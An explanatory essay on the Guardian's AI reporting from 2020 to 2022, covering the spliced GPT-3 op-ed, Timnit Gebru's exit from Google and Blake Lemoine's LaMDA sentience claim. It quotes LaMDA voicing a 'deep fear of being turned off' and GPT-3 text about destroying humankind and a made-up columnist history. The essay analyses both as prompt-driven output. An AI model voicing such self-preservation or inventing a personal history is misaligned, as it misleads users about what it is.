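# The Guardian's coverage of AI, 2020 to 2022: from GPT-3 to ChatGPT

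## The Guardian's AI reporting and who wrote it

The Guardian is a centre-left British daily newspaper. John Edward Taylor founded it in Manchester in 1821, and it is now based in London. The Scott Trust owns the paper and exists to keep it free of commercial and political interference. Its print circulation was about 105,000 in July 2021. The website reaches far more people, many of them outside Britain.

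Between January 2020 and December 2022 the Guardian covered artificial intelligence (AI) while programs that write fluent text went from a research curiosity to a free public product. Four episodes stand out. In September 2020 the Guardian ran an opinion article generated with GPT-3, a program from the American company OpenAI. That December Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, left Google after a dispute. In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly claimed that LaMDA, the company's conversational program, was sentient, meaning it had feelings or experiences. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public.

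### News and opinion, London and New York

A newspaper's news and opinion desks do different work. Amana Fontanella-Khan, the Guardian US opinion editor who commissioned the GPT-3 article in 2020, described both to the trade magazine Press Gazette. *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece* (Tobitt, 2020) reports that she saw an opinion editor's task as finding voices that make readers think differently. Writers send in pieces, and the desk edits them and publishes the most interesting arguments. A regular news article, she said, "still requires someone to interview people". An opinion piece is therefore poor evidence of how a paper reports a subject, though readers who see it on the same website may not notice the difference.

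The other division is geographical. Guardian US opened in New York in September 2011 and publishes only online. The trade site Journalism.co.uk explained the move in *Guardian online editor Janine Gibson to lead new US charge* (2011). About eight million people in the United States already used the site in February of that year, and 60 per cent of its traffic came from outside the UK. Gibson said she wanted to improve coverage of America, and of the world for American readers. All four episodes of 2020 to 2022 concerned American companies, so staff on either side of the Atlantic could have been expected to cover them.

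### Language models and prompts

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters; GPT-3 has 175 billion. In training, the program receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure compares this prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the program gave to the right token. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6, so confident mistakes produce large errors. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Any grammar or facts the program reproduces come from regularities in the text, because nobody typed them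 in.

A user gets writing out of a trained model by supplying a prompt, which the model continues or answers. The program computes probabilities for the next token, picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats. The pick usually involves some chance, so one prompt can yield many different texts, and the prompt's wording affects all of them. Liam Porr, the computer science student who ran GPT-3 for the Guardian, told Tobitt that the model has no opinion of its own and returns the strings of words that most often go with the prompt on the internet. A prompt about liberal politics, for example, will probably bring up high taxes. This explanation is simplified, since GPT-3 did not search the internet as it wrote, but it conveys the main point that a sentence beginning "I believe" is a continuation of a prompt and not, by itself, a report of a belief.

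LaMDA worked on the same principle, but Google trained it on dialogue as well as documents, 1.56 trillion words in all. Google then tuned it with examples that people had rated for sensibleness, interest and safety. Google intended its replies to hold a listener's attention.

| Date | Event | Who could use the program |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2020 | OpenAI offers access to GPT-3 | Selected users |
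| 18 May 2021 | Google announces LaMDA | Google staff |
| 18 November 2021 | OpenAI drops the waiting list for GPT-3 | Anyone who signs up in a supported country, including the UK and the United States |
| 11 May 2022 | Google announces a second version of LaMDA | Google staff; from August, some Americans who signed up for a test app |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI opens ChatGPT | Anyone, free of charge |

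When the Guardian ran its GPT-3 article, most of its readers could not try the program, and LaMDA was still closed to the public when Lemoine spoke out. Readers had to rely on other people's accounts of what the software did, which gave the press unusual influence.

### What the coverage was about

Earlier research gave some reason to expect the Guardian, a left-leaning paper, to stress ethics and discrimination in its AI coverage. *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), a study of British coverage by J. Scott Brennen and colleagues for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, found that left-leaning outlets stressed those topics, while right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics.

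*The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) provides the most figures on the Guardian itself. It is a content analysis, which sorts and counts features of many texts by fixed rules. It covers 3,098 articles from four outlets, published between January 2010 and May 2021, that mentioned AI at least twice in the body or once in the title or summary. The Guardian published 1,249 of them, or 40 per cent, more than any other outlet in the study.

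The researchers looked for frames, the angles from which news stories present an issue, in the articles' vocabulary rather than starting from a list. They kept the nouns, verbs and adjectives, removed very rare and very common words, and gave each remaining word more weight in an article if it was frequent there and scarce in the rest. They then grouped the articles with k-means clustering, a standard procedure that places a number of centre points, assigns each article to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its articles, and repeats until the groups stop changing. They chose 14 groups, using a common rule of thumb for when further splitting adds little, and named each one based on its ten most typical words. Two people then coded 210 articles by hand and agreed with the computer's choice of frame in 90 per cent of cases.

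The biggest group, "Robots in Culture", had 691 articles. Its typical words include *fiction*, *story*, *book* and *novel*, so a good part of the coverage classed as AI was probably about novels and television. Research came next with 564 articles, followed by automated products and services (298) and governance (294). Automation of labour had only 93. None of the groups centred on programs that write text, although the sample runs for almost a year after GPT-3's release.

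Coverage across the four outlets grew until 2018 and then fell, which Nguyen and Hekman read as a possible hype cycle. The Guardian's GPT-3 article and Gebru's departure from Google both came after the peak. The subject had also become more political, with articles in the governance group rising from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019.

The researchers also searched for words that signal four kinds of risk. References to data bias, meaning discrimination by automated systems, appeared in 931 articles, 30 per cent of the sample. Surveillance appeared in 756, cybercrime and cyberwar in 621, and false or misleading information in 279; one article could count under several headings. These counts are safer to use than the paper's printed percentages, which do not match them. The paper puts data bias at 56.2 per cent of the articles that mention a risk, but 931 out of the stated 1,761 is 53 per cent. In the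 governance group, 204 of 294 articles mentioned bias. Because the counts come from searches for words such as *racism* and *sexism*, they do not distinguish an investigation of a biased system from a passing remark.

These results, including the 2018 peak and the lead of data bias, are for all four outlets together, though the Guardian's 40 per cent share gives it a lot of weight in the totals. Tone is one of the few things Nguyen and Hekman broke down by outlet. They started with a list of positive and negative words, estimated how close other words in the articles were to those on the list, and gave each article a score.

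| Outlet | Articles | Average tone | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gizmodo | 701 | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| Wired | 694 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| The Guardian | 1,249 | −0.02 | 1.01 |
| The New York Times | 454 | −0.15 | 0.85 |

The Guardian's average score of −0.02 is effectively neutral. The standard deviation shows that individual articles varied widely, so the coverage could still include plenty of enthusiasm and plenty of alarm. Nguyen and Hekman suggest that the politics of the Guardian and the New York Times may explain why both scored below the two technology titles. That may be so, but politics alone would not predict that the Guardian would score closer to Wired than to the New York Times.

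### Whose voice

*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) examines one quality paper and one tabloid from each of Britain, the United States, Germany and Switzerland. The British papers are the Guardian and the Sun. The study covers 14 November 2020 to 17 November 2022, which includes Gebru's exit and Lemoine's claim but begins two months after the GPT-3 article and ends 13 days before ChatGPT's release.

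A search for "artificial intelligence" in English and German returned 2,594 articles. Eleven trained coders read them and dropped those that mentioned AI without discussing it, which left 1,588. The coders marked every frame in these articles, using six types fixed in advance, and noted whether the speaker was the journalist or a business person, scientist, politician or other source.

Journalists supplied 62.6 per cent of the frames, people from business 13.4 per cent, scientists 11.5 per cent and politicians 3.2 per cent. The most common frame was progress, at 35.5 per cent. It covers both the practical uses of AI and concrete harms such as misuse, though the favourable version was more common. Scientific and technical uncertainty came second, at 16 per cent, and ethics and morality was the least common of the six frames.

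That can be consistent with the 931 articles that mention data bias, because the two studies counted different things. A word search counts an article with a single reference to discrimination, while Zai and colleagues looked for a storyline about right and wrong. The mix of newspapers also differed, and half of the eight were tabloids. The published results pool all eight, so they don't show whether the Guardian gave ethics more room than the others, as the work of Brennen and colleagues would suggest.

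Two sampling choices matter particularly for the Guardian. Zai and colleagues used only print editions, to avoid duplicates, which excluded articles published only on the website, including online-only work from Guardian US. They also left out "AI" as a search term because it returned too many irrelevant results, such as authors' initials, so they would have missed articles that used only the abbreviation.

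Zai and colleagues ran a computer analysis alongside the human one. Both methods ranked progress first and ethics last, but within the progress and economic frames, human coders found mostly favourable positions while the software found mostly unfavourable ones. Zai and colleagues attribute this difference to the software's limited ability to interpret context. Nguyen and Hekman measured tone with a different technique, but it also works from words and cannot follow an argument, so the Guardian's score of −0.02 is less reliable than the two decimal places make it look.

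The software also attributed only 14.6 per cent of the voices to journalists and 32.8 per cent to politicians. It counted named people and organisations that appeared as the subject of a sentence, and reporters rarely name themselves in their own copy, so the human count is better here. If it holds for the Guardian too, most of the interpretation its readers saw came from the paper's own writers, so it matters who they were.

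### How much of it was Alex Hern?

Nguyen and Hekman found 1,098 authors across their four outlets, including a handful of very productive specialists. Cade Metz alone wrote close to 200 articles for Wired and the New York Times, about a sixth of those two outlets' combined total. Nguyen and Hekman judged the Guardian "a bit more balanced", since only a few of its authors, such as the technology journalist Alex Hern and the science journalist Ian Sample, had written more than 20 articles each. These findings support calling Hern one of the paper's more prolific writers on AI, but not crediting him with much of its coverage, as is often done.

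Hern wrote more than 20 of the Guardian's 1,249 articles, but the paper gives no exact figure. His total could be 21, which is under 2 per cent, or several times that. The paper also gives no figure for 2020 to 2022, and its data end in May 2021, before LaMDA became widely known and before ChatGPT was released.

Hern's career makes a large contribution plausible. Roush (2024), in *Guardian tech editor Hern is departing*, reported that he was leaving after 11 years, which puts him on the staff throughout the period. Roush lists AI among Hern's subjects, alongside malware, privacy, virtual reality and search engines. *Alex Hern*, a speaker profile from SXSW London, adds that he had been UK technology editor and later became AI writer at The Economist. The Economist presumably wanted someone with a record in the field, but his hiring doesn't establish his share of the Guardian's output three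 or four years earlier.

Another senior journalist on the beat was Dan Milmo, who became global technology editor in September 2021, according to Live Forever Club's *Dan Milmo*, a short profile on a membership site and not a strong source. The American side later had its own technology editor, Blake Montgomery. Roush (2023), in *Guardian hires Montgomery to be US tech editor*, reported his appointment in September 2023, after the period had ended. So Hern was one of a few regular AI writers at a paper where many people wrote about the subject occasionally. The GPT-3 article of September 2020 came from the opinion pages, where Fontanella-Khan commissioned it, rather than from the technology reporters.

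## The September 2020 opinion article generated with GPT-3

On Tuesday 8 September 2020 the Guardian published "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" on its opinion pages. The article is just over 1,100 words long and argues, in the first person, that people need not fear AI. Tobitt reported that by that Friday readers had shared it more than 46,000 times and it had reached the website's ten most-read list. The count had passed 58,000 by the following week, according to TechTalks' *The Guardian’s GPT-3-written article misleads readers about AI. Here’s why* (2020). The Guardian explained its method at the end of the article, so some people who shared it may not have read the explanation.

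### Liam Porr's earlier blog

Fontanella-Khan had the idea after reading an AI-written bedtime story. She worked with Porr, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, who had already published a blog post written by GPT-3. Porr had no access to GPT-3 that summer, so he asked a PhD student who did for help. According to MultiLingual's *The GPT-3 AI Language Model Might Be on Your Newsfeed*, Porr wrote a script for the student to run. The script gave GPT-3 a headline and an introduction and requested several complete versions of a blog post. Porr picked the best version, changed little or nothing, and posted it under the pen name Adolos.

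The first post, "Feeling unproductive? Maybe you should stop overthinking", reached number one on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The blog drew 26,000 views and 60 subscribers in one or two weeks, depending on the account. Many technology outlets took this as proof that a program had fooled thousands of people.

TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020) is more sceptical. Only one of the 22 comment threads on Hacker News endorsed the post's points. Most commenters swapped their own experiences of being unproductive, and some debated the title, which Porr had written. Views measure only clicks, and the blog's other posts got few shares. Several commenters guessed that GPT-3 was the author.

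Porr had chosen self-help because he thought GPT-3 was good at emotional language and bad at "hard logic and rational thinking". The Guardian gave GPT-3 a harder task, because an opinion article has to argue a case.

### One prompt, eight drafts

Hinton and Wagemans (2022), in *How persuasive is AI-generated argumentation?*, print the whole prompt, which they attribute jointly to Guardian staff and Porr. It begins with an introduction in a machine's voice, which includes Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race, followed by the assurance "Artificial Intelligence will not destroy humans. Believe me." The prompt then gives instructions to write about 500 words in simple, concise language and focus on "why humans have nothing to fear from AI". It also supplies reasons: AI will make life easier and safer, and driverless cars will make roads safer because computers are less prone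 to error than people.

Porr generated eight outputs because GPT-3's quality varied. Fontanella-Khan combined the parts she considered "most thought-provoking" into one article. In their note beneath it, which TechTalks quotes, the editors said they had cut lines and paragraphs and rearranged some of them, and that this took less time than editing many human op-eds. Eight drafts of 500 words would total 4,000 words, so the article used roughly a quarter of the output, though GPT-3 did not always keep to the word limit.

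| Part of the article | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Headline | The Guardian |
| Thesis that people need not fear AI | The prompt |
| Opening lines about Hawking and "Believe me" | The prompt |
| Most sentences in the body | GPT-3 |
| Choice of passages, and cuts | Guardian editors |
| Order of passages | GPT-3 within a draft, Guardian editors across drafts |

Even some professional writers credited GPT-3 with words from the prompt. Junkee's *‘The Guardian’ Published An Op-Ed By An AI* quotes the "Believe me" passage as GPT-3's own argument. Laura Smith, who wrote about the article for California Magazine in 2021 and had interviewed Porr for the magazine's podcast, credits the same lines to "the robotic author". But those lines were in the prompt, so at most GPT-3 repeated them. Porr told Smith that all the content came from GPT-3's output, "but not verbatim". That may be true of the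 body, but it omits that the opening came from the prompt.

### The best of eight

A hypothetical example shows how much the selection could have mattered. Suppose each draft independently has a 30 per cent chance of containing a good passage on some point. The chance that all eight drafts lack one is 0.7^8, or about 6 per cent, so an editor has about a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one.

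Splicing drafts together increases the advantage without making the program any better. Suppose the article needs good passages on five points, and each draft has an independent 30 per cent chance of a good passage on each point. A single draft has all five about 0.2 per cent of the time (0.3⁵). If the editor must print one of the eight drafts whole, at least one will have all five about 2 per cent of the time. If the editor can take each passage from a different draft, the chance of finding a good passage is about 94 per cent for each point and about 74 per cent for all five (0.942⁵).

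Nobody outside the project knows the real success rate. Gwern Branwen, who published a large collection of GPT-3 samples, estimated that about one fiction sample in five was worth showing off, compared with one in 100 for GPT-2 (cited in Dale, 2020, *GPT-3*). At one in five, eight attempts give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success.

GPT-3 could also write convincingly without an editor. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the program, OpenAI's researchers gave it 25 headlines and subtitles from a news site, with three earlier articles as examples. Software selected the outputs to prevent cherry-picking. About 80 Americans then judged whether articles of roughly 200 words came from a person or a machine. They were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing and 86 per cent for articles by a deliberately bad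 model. Accuracy for GPT-3 was also 52 per cent in a second test, with articles of about 500 words. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) reports a similar result, 49.9 per cent, from evaluators who saw stories and other text.

These experiments make it unlikely that the Guardian's unused drafts were mostly gibberish, as some critics suspected. The judges only had to say who or what had written a text, so the experiments do not show that any of the drafts argued well. As of late 2026, a free chatbot can write a coherent opinion article of this length in one attempt, without an editor splicing drafts together.

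### Objections and the editor's reply

Critics responded within hours. The Next Web's *The Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) complained that The Guardian had published neither the original drafts nor its edits, so nobody could tell whether the program or the editors deserved more credit. The science writer Martin Robbins compared the method to pasting together lines from a few dozen spam emails and "claiming the spammers composed Hamlet". Daniel Leufer, a fellow at the technology organisation Mozilla, called it "an absolute joke". He wanted to see the eight essays, and thought that splicing them added to the hype and misinformed people who would not read the fine print.

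Charlie Beckett, who ran a project on journalism and AI at the London School of Economics, told Tobitt that he too wanted to see the raw material. He found it odd that the Guardian waited until the end to mention that people had written the prompts and edited the text. He also regretted the "tired cliché of 'scary robots'" in the headline of an article about software.

Fontanella-Khan replied that the paper had followed its normal editing process. "It's what we do with human writers," she said. The drafts varied from cheeky to earnest, and she wanted readers to see that range, which a single draft would not have shown. Running all eight seemed "too much".

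Her reply addresses the complaint that the Guardian edited the text at all. An explainer from RMIT, an Australian university, supports her. Its author, who had used GPT-2 to write song lyrics, thought the comparison with editing a person "sounds about right".

The comparison with human writers is a weaker answer to Leufer. People don't read a columnist to find out whether humans can write, but this headline invited them to judge what a machine could do, and the editing altered the evidence. The number of drafts also weakens the comparison. According to the TechTalks critique, none of the many publications its writer had worked with had ever asked for eight versions of an article in order to choose the best parts. The combined article showed that GPT-3 could produce several tones, but it hid how often each appeared and how much weak material surrounded it. Fontanella-Khan called the result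 "representative of what the best outputs of GPT-3 can be", but her critics were asking about its typical outputs.

The Guardian partly met the demand for drafts. Hinton and Wagemans describe a follow-up by its US opinion editors, dated 11 September, that printed one output in full and listed faults in the outputs, such as not keeping to the word limit and including random lists found on the internet. Hinton and Wagemans think the printed draft could not have passed as a normal opinion piece. That casts doubt on the editors' original statement that they could have run one essay whole, though one of the other seven drafts may have been better. The Guardian had still not published the full set when Dale wrote in December.

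Fontanella-Khan's reply does not address the late disclosure or the headline. The note at the end accurately disclosed the splicing, but it contradicted the word "entire" in the headline, and Junkee told its readers that an AI had written the whole piece. According to Hinton and Wagemans, the article soon drew more than 1,000 comments, many about the headline. The headline's factual claim about who wrote the article was false, though Dale calls the experiment "playful" and the editors may have meant the robot as a joke.

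Beckett also called the project a "great example" of text generation working best under the control of human journalists, and "a reasonable piece of journalism" that had started an interesting debate in the comments. He was glad that the Guardian had covered the subject, though he counted "more human than robot errors". A few days later, Smith writes, the Guardian published a reply by Albert Fox Cahn, "A human wrote this article. You shouldn't be scared of GPT-3", which argued that the program was impressive but useless without human inputs and edits.

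### What the promises are worth

The article's promises not to harm humans are not evidence of what aims GPT-3 had, or that it had any. The prompt included a request for reassurance and a promise for GPT-3 to continue from, and GPT-3 would probably have produced threats if the prompt had requested them.

The prompt told GPT-3 to explain why humans have nothing to fear from AI, but the article still included threatening statements. Mind Matters' *Did GPT-3 Really Write That Guardian Essay Without Human Help?* (2020) quotes the line "I know that I will not be able to avoid destroying humankind", which the Guardian article blames on the misguided goals of human programmers. Anyone who takes the article's promises not to harm humans as sincere would have to take this line as sincere too. Robitzki, in *Major Newspaper Publishes Op-Ed Written by GPT-3*, found the individual paragraphs often coherent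 but noted that many of the talking points involved violence and gore.

Other first-person statements were plainly invented. In one, the supposed author complains that editors killed its earlier op-eds, probably because it is an AI. In another, it quotes an American reader who finds its writing entertaining. GPT-3 had never worked as a columnist and kept no memory from one run to the next. These sentences resemble what columnists write, as one would expect from its training, and the same caution applies when a chatbot describes its own feelings.

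### How good were the arguments?

Hinton and Wagemans analysed the article's reasoning in a study published in the journal *Argument and Computation*. Nine of the article's 17 paragraphs seemed to them to contain an argument. The rest held unsupported assertions, questions or text from the prompt. They examined five arguments closely, leaving out repetitions and two passages that argued against the article's thesis.

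They rewrote each argument in the form "conclusion, because premise" and tested it, and only one argument passed. To pass, an argument needed a relevant conclusion that said more than the premise, an acceptable premise that supported the conclusion, and clear, consistent wording.

- Humans need not worry about fighting AI, because they have nothing to fear. This is circular.
- AI needs attention, because other living things do. The text means emotional attention, and Hinton and Wagemans hold that an AI has no emotions.
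- The program is a servant of humans, because it only does what humans program it to do. They accept this one.
- The article contributes to the debate about AI, because an American reader said so. An unnamed reader is no authority.
- Robots should have rights, because "we" have rights and robots are just like "us". The supposed author is itself a robot, so it is unclear who "we" are. The point is also off the topic.

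The accepted argument gives the thesis little support. A servant can still hurt people if its master orders it to, and Hinton and Wagemans note that humans have good reason to fear other humans.

Hinton and Wagemans's fourth verdict seems harsh. In the passage they quote, the supposed author hopes to contribute to the debate and then mentions the reader's remark, without saying that one proves the other. They added the "because" themselves. They also tested no human opinion articles for comparison, so their figure of one in five doesn't measure how far GPT-3 fell short of a columnist. But the editors had already removed a lot of irrelevant material, so the unedited drafts would probably have done worse. The result fits Porr's view that GPT-3 was better at language than at logic.

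### GPT-3 in other outlets

Dale compared eight headlines about GPT-3 from the summer of 2020. The four from the technology press praised the program but noted its limits. MIT Technology Review, for instance, called it both "shockingly good" and "completely mindless". The general press sounded more anxious. The BBC asked "Have we seen our future?", and the Telegraph said people should be "very worried about AI-generated text". Dale found the articles generally calmer than their headlines and mostly accurate about the program's weaknesses. The Guardian's headline was also anxious, but its article was a demonstration of GPT-3, and no reporter explained what the program got wrong.

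MIT Technology Review's July article, *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good*, explained the program's range, from short stories to computer code, along with its sexist and racist output and its lack of common sense. It also quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "the GPT-3 hype is way too much". In August the magazine published *GPT-3, Bloviator*, in which Marcus and Davis (2020) gave the program everyday situations to continue. According to TechTalks, GPT-3 wrote that a person died from drinking grape juice and recommended sawing up a door to get a table into a room.

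Other publications had already found clearer ways to present a language model's writing, and Dale describes two that used GPT-2. The New Yorker ran an interactive article that let readers reveal GPT-2's continuations of the human-written text at several points, so they could see which words came from the machine. The Economist had GPT-2 answer a youth essay question on climate change and asked a team of judges to assess the results.

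## Two stories from inside Google: Timnit Gebru and Blake Lemoine

Three months after the GPT-3 article, language models became a subject of ordinary news reporting at the Guardian. Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left the company on 2 December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of these models. Lemoine made his claim about LaMDA 18 months later. Both employees took their case to the public and Google disputed what they said, so reporters had to weigh each employee's account against the company's.

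### The paper, the email and the exit

Gebru was already known for her research on racial bias in facial recognition. She and her co-authors submitted the disputed paper to an academic conference in October 2020, according to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*. Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits of having a seat at the table* reports that Google had approved the paper internally, but then objected and asked Gebru to retract it or remove her name.

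Gebru replied that she would take her name off the paper if Google met certain conditions, including explaining how it had reviewed the paper. If Google refused, the two sides would agree on a date for her to leave. She also emailed an internal list for women in Google's AI research group and their allies. In that email, which Casey Newton published in his Platformer article *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, she told colleagues to stop writing documents because the documents made no difference.

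Gebru and Google disagree about whether she was fired or resigned. *Google silences and then fires a Black artificial-intelligence expert* (Columbia Journalism Review [CJR], 2020) quotes her announcement on Twitter that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, had fired her over the email. She said her superiors had treated her conditions as a resignation and made it immediate because parts of the email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* (Kahn, 2020) reported that Dean told staff she had offered to resign and Google had accepted.

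The two accounts agree on most of the facts. They differ on whether Gebru resigned by offering to leave later if talks failed. Google chose the date and gave her conduct as the reason, which looks more like a dismissal, though Gebru had herself raised the possibility of leaving.

Dean also defended the decision on the paper. He said that Google's reviewers had received it a day before the deadline instead of the usual two weeks, and that it "ignored too much relevant research", including work on reducing the problems it described. Gebru called the review opaque and irregular. Critics suspected a commercial motive, since Google already used a large language model in its search engine. The published paper doesn't show whether Dean's criticism was fair, because its authors were still revising it after Gebru had left. Its footnotes cite web pages that they consulted in January 2021.

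### What "Stochastic Parrots" argues

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, ask whether language models can be too big. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. The paper lists one of its four authors as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", while the slides for a later talk, Bender (2022), *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, list Margaret Mitchell. Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team with Gebru until Google dismissed her too, in 2021.

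Their first argument concerns carbon emissions. The average person is responsible for about five tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and an earlier study estimated that training one model emitted 284 tonnes, or about 57 people's annual emissions. That figure includes an automated search through many possible designs, so it is far higher than the emissions from a typical training run. Training BERT, a Google language model, was estimated to take about as much energy as one flight across America. Bender and colleagues also question whether the people harmed by climate change benefit from large models. People in the Maldives, for example, may lose their islands to rising seas, but nobody builds large models in their language, Dhivehi.

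The second argument is that even a huge collection of web text over-represents some people. GPT-2's training text came from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were aged 18 to 29. OpenAI later filtered GPT-3's web text to resemble GPT-2's. The makers of another large dataset discarded every page that contained any of about 400 banned words, mostly sexual ones, which also removed text by and for LGBTQ people. Bender and colleagues want developers to collect only as much text as they can afford to document, because they cannot trace the source of a bias in undocumented data.

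The title comes from the third argument. A language model learns from the form of language alone, without access to what the writers meant. Readers are used to looking for a speaker's intention, so they find one in the program's text too, although nobody meant what it says or is responsible for its truth. Bender and colleagues call such a program a "stochastic parrot" (stochastic means involving chance) because it strings words together by probability, "without any reference to meaning".

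Bender and colleagues take one of their examples of harm from a Guardian report of October 2017. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning", into "attack them" in Hebrew. They list wrongful arrest among the harms in their conclusion. The man did mean something by his post, so the case is about people trusting a fluent mistranslation.

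The third argument is the most open to challenge. A program might learn a good deal about the world from the way people combine words, and language models have since become far more capable than any the paper discusses. That weakens the paper's suggestion that building ever larger models might lead researchers "down the garden path". The points about cost and data don't depend on the third argument, and the same is true of the conclusion's warning that programs designed to imitate humans believably "bring risk of extreme harms".

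### The open letter and a Guardian reporter's tweet

Gebru's supporters published an open letter on Medium late on Thursday 3 December, according to TechTarget. The signatories called her dismissal "an act of retaliation", Allyn (2020) reported for the American broadcaster NPR in *Google employees say scientist's ouster was unprecedented research censorship*. They wanted Google to explain how it had rejected the paper and to commit to academic freedom.

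By mid-morning Pacific time on 4 December, the letter had more than 1,400 signatures, nearly 600 of them from Google staff, according to Kahn. On 10 December CJR reported more than 1,200 signatures from Google employees and more than 1,500 from academic researchers. Two undated counts are higher and presumably later. Gizmodo reports more than 1,500 Google employees and some 2,000 outside supporters, while *Google research leadership stop the tech talent pipeline*, a pledge by students not to work for Google, cites 2,695 employees and 4,302 outside supporters.

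CJR also quotes Julia Carrie Wong, a technology reporter at the Guardian, who compared Gebru's treatment with that of Andy Rubin, a former Google executive. She wrote that Google had given Rubin "$90m and a hero's farewell" despite credible allegations of sexual misconduct, while it "unceremoniously fired" a prominent researcher over a somewhat critical email.

Wong made the comparison on Twitter, so it is not evidence of what the Guardian printed. She accepted Gebru's account that Google had fired her, and presented the case as a story about how the company treats its staff. The quoted tweet does not mention language models or the paper. There seems to be no independent description of the Guardian's own articles about Gebru's exit, so their content remains unchecked. It is also unclear whether they contained original reporting, though Platformer had already published the text of Gebru's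 email.

### Lemoine's suspension

Google had assigned Lemoine to find out whether LaMDA showed prejudice, for example against particular religions. He told NPR that he also talked to it about religion out of personal interest, "and then one day it told me it had a soul" (*The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'...*). Lemoine, who describes himself as a Christian mystic priest, took his case to his superiors, but two of them, vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas and head of responsible innovation Jen Gennai, rejected it.

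| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 and 30 March | Lemoine and a colleague hold nine conversations with LaMDA |
| 6 June | Google puts Lemoine on paid leave |
| 11 June | The Washington Post publishes Nitasha Tiku's report on him |
| By 12 June | Lemoine has published an edited transcript |
| By 31 July | Google has dismissed him |

Lemoine himself gave the Post the date of his leave, according to SiliconANGLE (2022). He also announced the leave on Medium the same day, according to KTVZ's *No, Google's AI is not sentient*. Bloomberg Law's *Google Suspends AI Engineer Who Made Sentient Bot Claims* (2022) correctly reports that Google first suspended him for sharing confidential information with third parties, and that he then went public.

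Several outlets reversed this order. NPR placed the suspension after both the transcript and the Post's profile. Prater (2022), in *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient*, and the academic news site The Conversation placed it after he published the conversations. The reversed order makes it look as if Google punished Lemoine for telling the public that its program was sentient. Google's stated grounds were the leak and what it considered provocative conduct. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim...*, gives two examples of such conduct: Lemoine had tried to hire a lawyer for LaMDA and had talked to members of a congressional committee about Google's ethics.

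A Google spokesperson told the Post that the company's ethicists and technologists had reviewed the claim and found no evidence that LaMDA was sentient "and lots of evidence against it". The company also said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to the program and that nobody else had made such a claim. On 31 July, Prater (2022) reported in *Google's AI chatbot* that Google had since fired Lemoine.

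### How LaMDA chooses a reply

Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, describe the program in detail. The largest version has 137 billion parameters, somewhat fewer than GPT-3. It generates several candidate replies and discards any whose estimated safety is too low. It then ranks the rest by this score:

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Each P is the program's estimate of the probability that human raters would give the reply that label. Suppose two replies each have a 0.9 chance of being rated sensible. A dull one with 0.4 for specific and 0.2 for interesting scores 3.3, while a livelier one with 0.8 and 0.7 scores 4.2, so the user sees the livelier one. LaMDA can also use a search system, a calculator and a translator, and revise a draft to match the results.

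Some of these design choices make Lemoine's conversations less surprising. Raters counted a reply as sensible only if it fitted the context and did not contradict anything earlier, so once a conversation has treated LaMDA as a person, replies consistent with that will tend to score well. They marked a reply as interesting if it was likely to "catch someone's attention", which talk of a soul probably would. When checking facts, raters did not ask for evidence for claims LaMDA made on behalf of an invented persona, such as "I baked three cakes last week".

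Thoppilan and colleagues found that a single line could establish a persona for LaMDA. They began a conversation with LaMDA introducing itself as Mount Everest, and raters judged 91 per cent of its replies to be in character. In one reply, it described itself as "very hard to climb".

Five months before the Post's report, Thoppilan and colleagues, including Agüera y Arcas, warned that people might attribute a personality to a program like LaMDA. Bender names three of the other co-authors, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, as contributors to "Stochastic Parrots", so some of the people who helped to build LaMDA had also worked on the best-known warning about programs like it.

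### The transcript as evidence

*Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), which Lemoine wrote for his colleagues, is more cautious than the headlines about him. It concedes that nobody can answer the question definitively yet and asks Google to take it seriously. Its case for sentience draws on conversations with LaMDA. The model used language creatively, interpreting a Zen riddle and making up a fable about a wise owl. It also described feelings, including "a very deep fear of being turned off", and an inner life with daily meditation and a soul like a "star-gate".

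Lemoine and his colleague had edited the nine conversations into one. They cut some material, reordered some exchanges and reworded some of their own prompts, marking each rewording. Lemoine said in the published version that they never edited LaMDA's responses, although they sometimes joined several into one. Readers saw a selection, as they had in the Guardian's GPT-3 article, but Lemoine was more open about this than the Guardian and gave his colleagues links to the full conversations.

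Lemoine's prompts also influenced LaMDA's answers. Near the start of the conversation, he told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know that it was sentient and asked if that was true, and the reply was yes. Google's spokesperson said the program "tends to follow along with prompts and leading questions".

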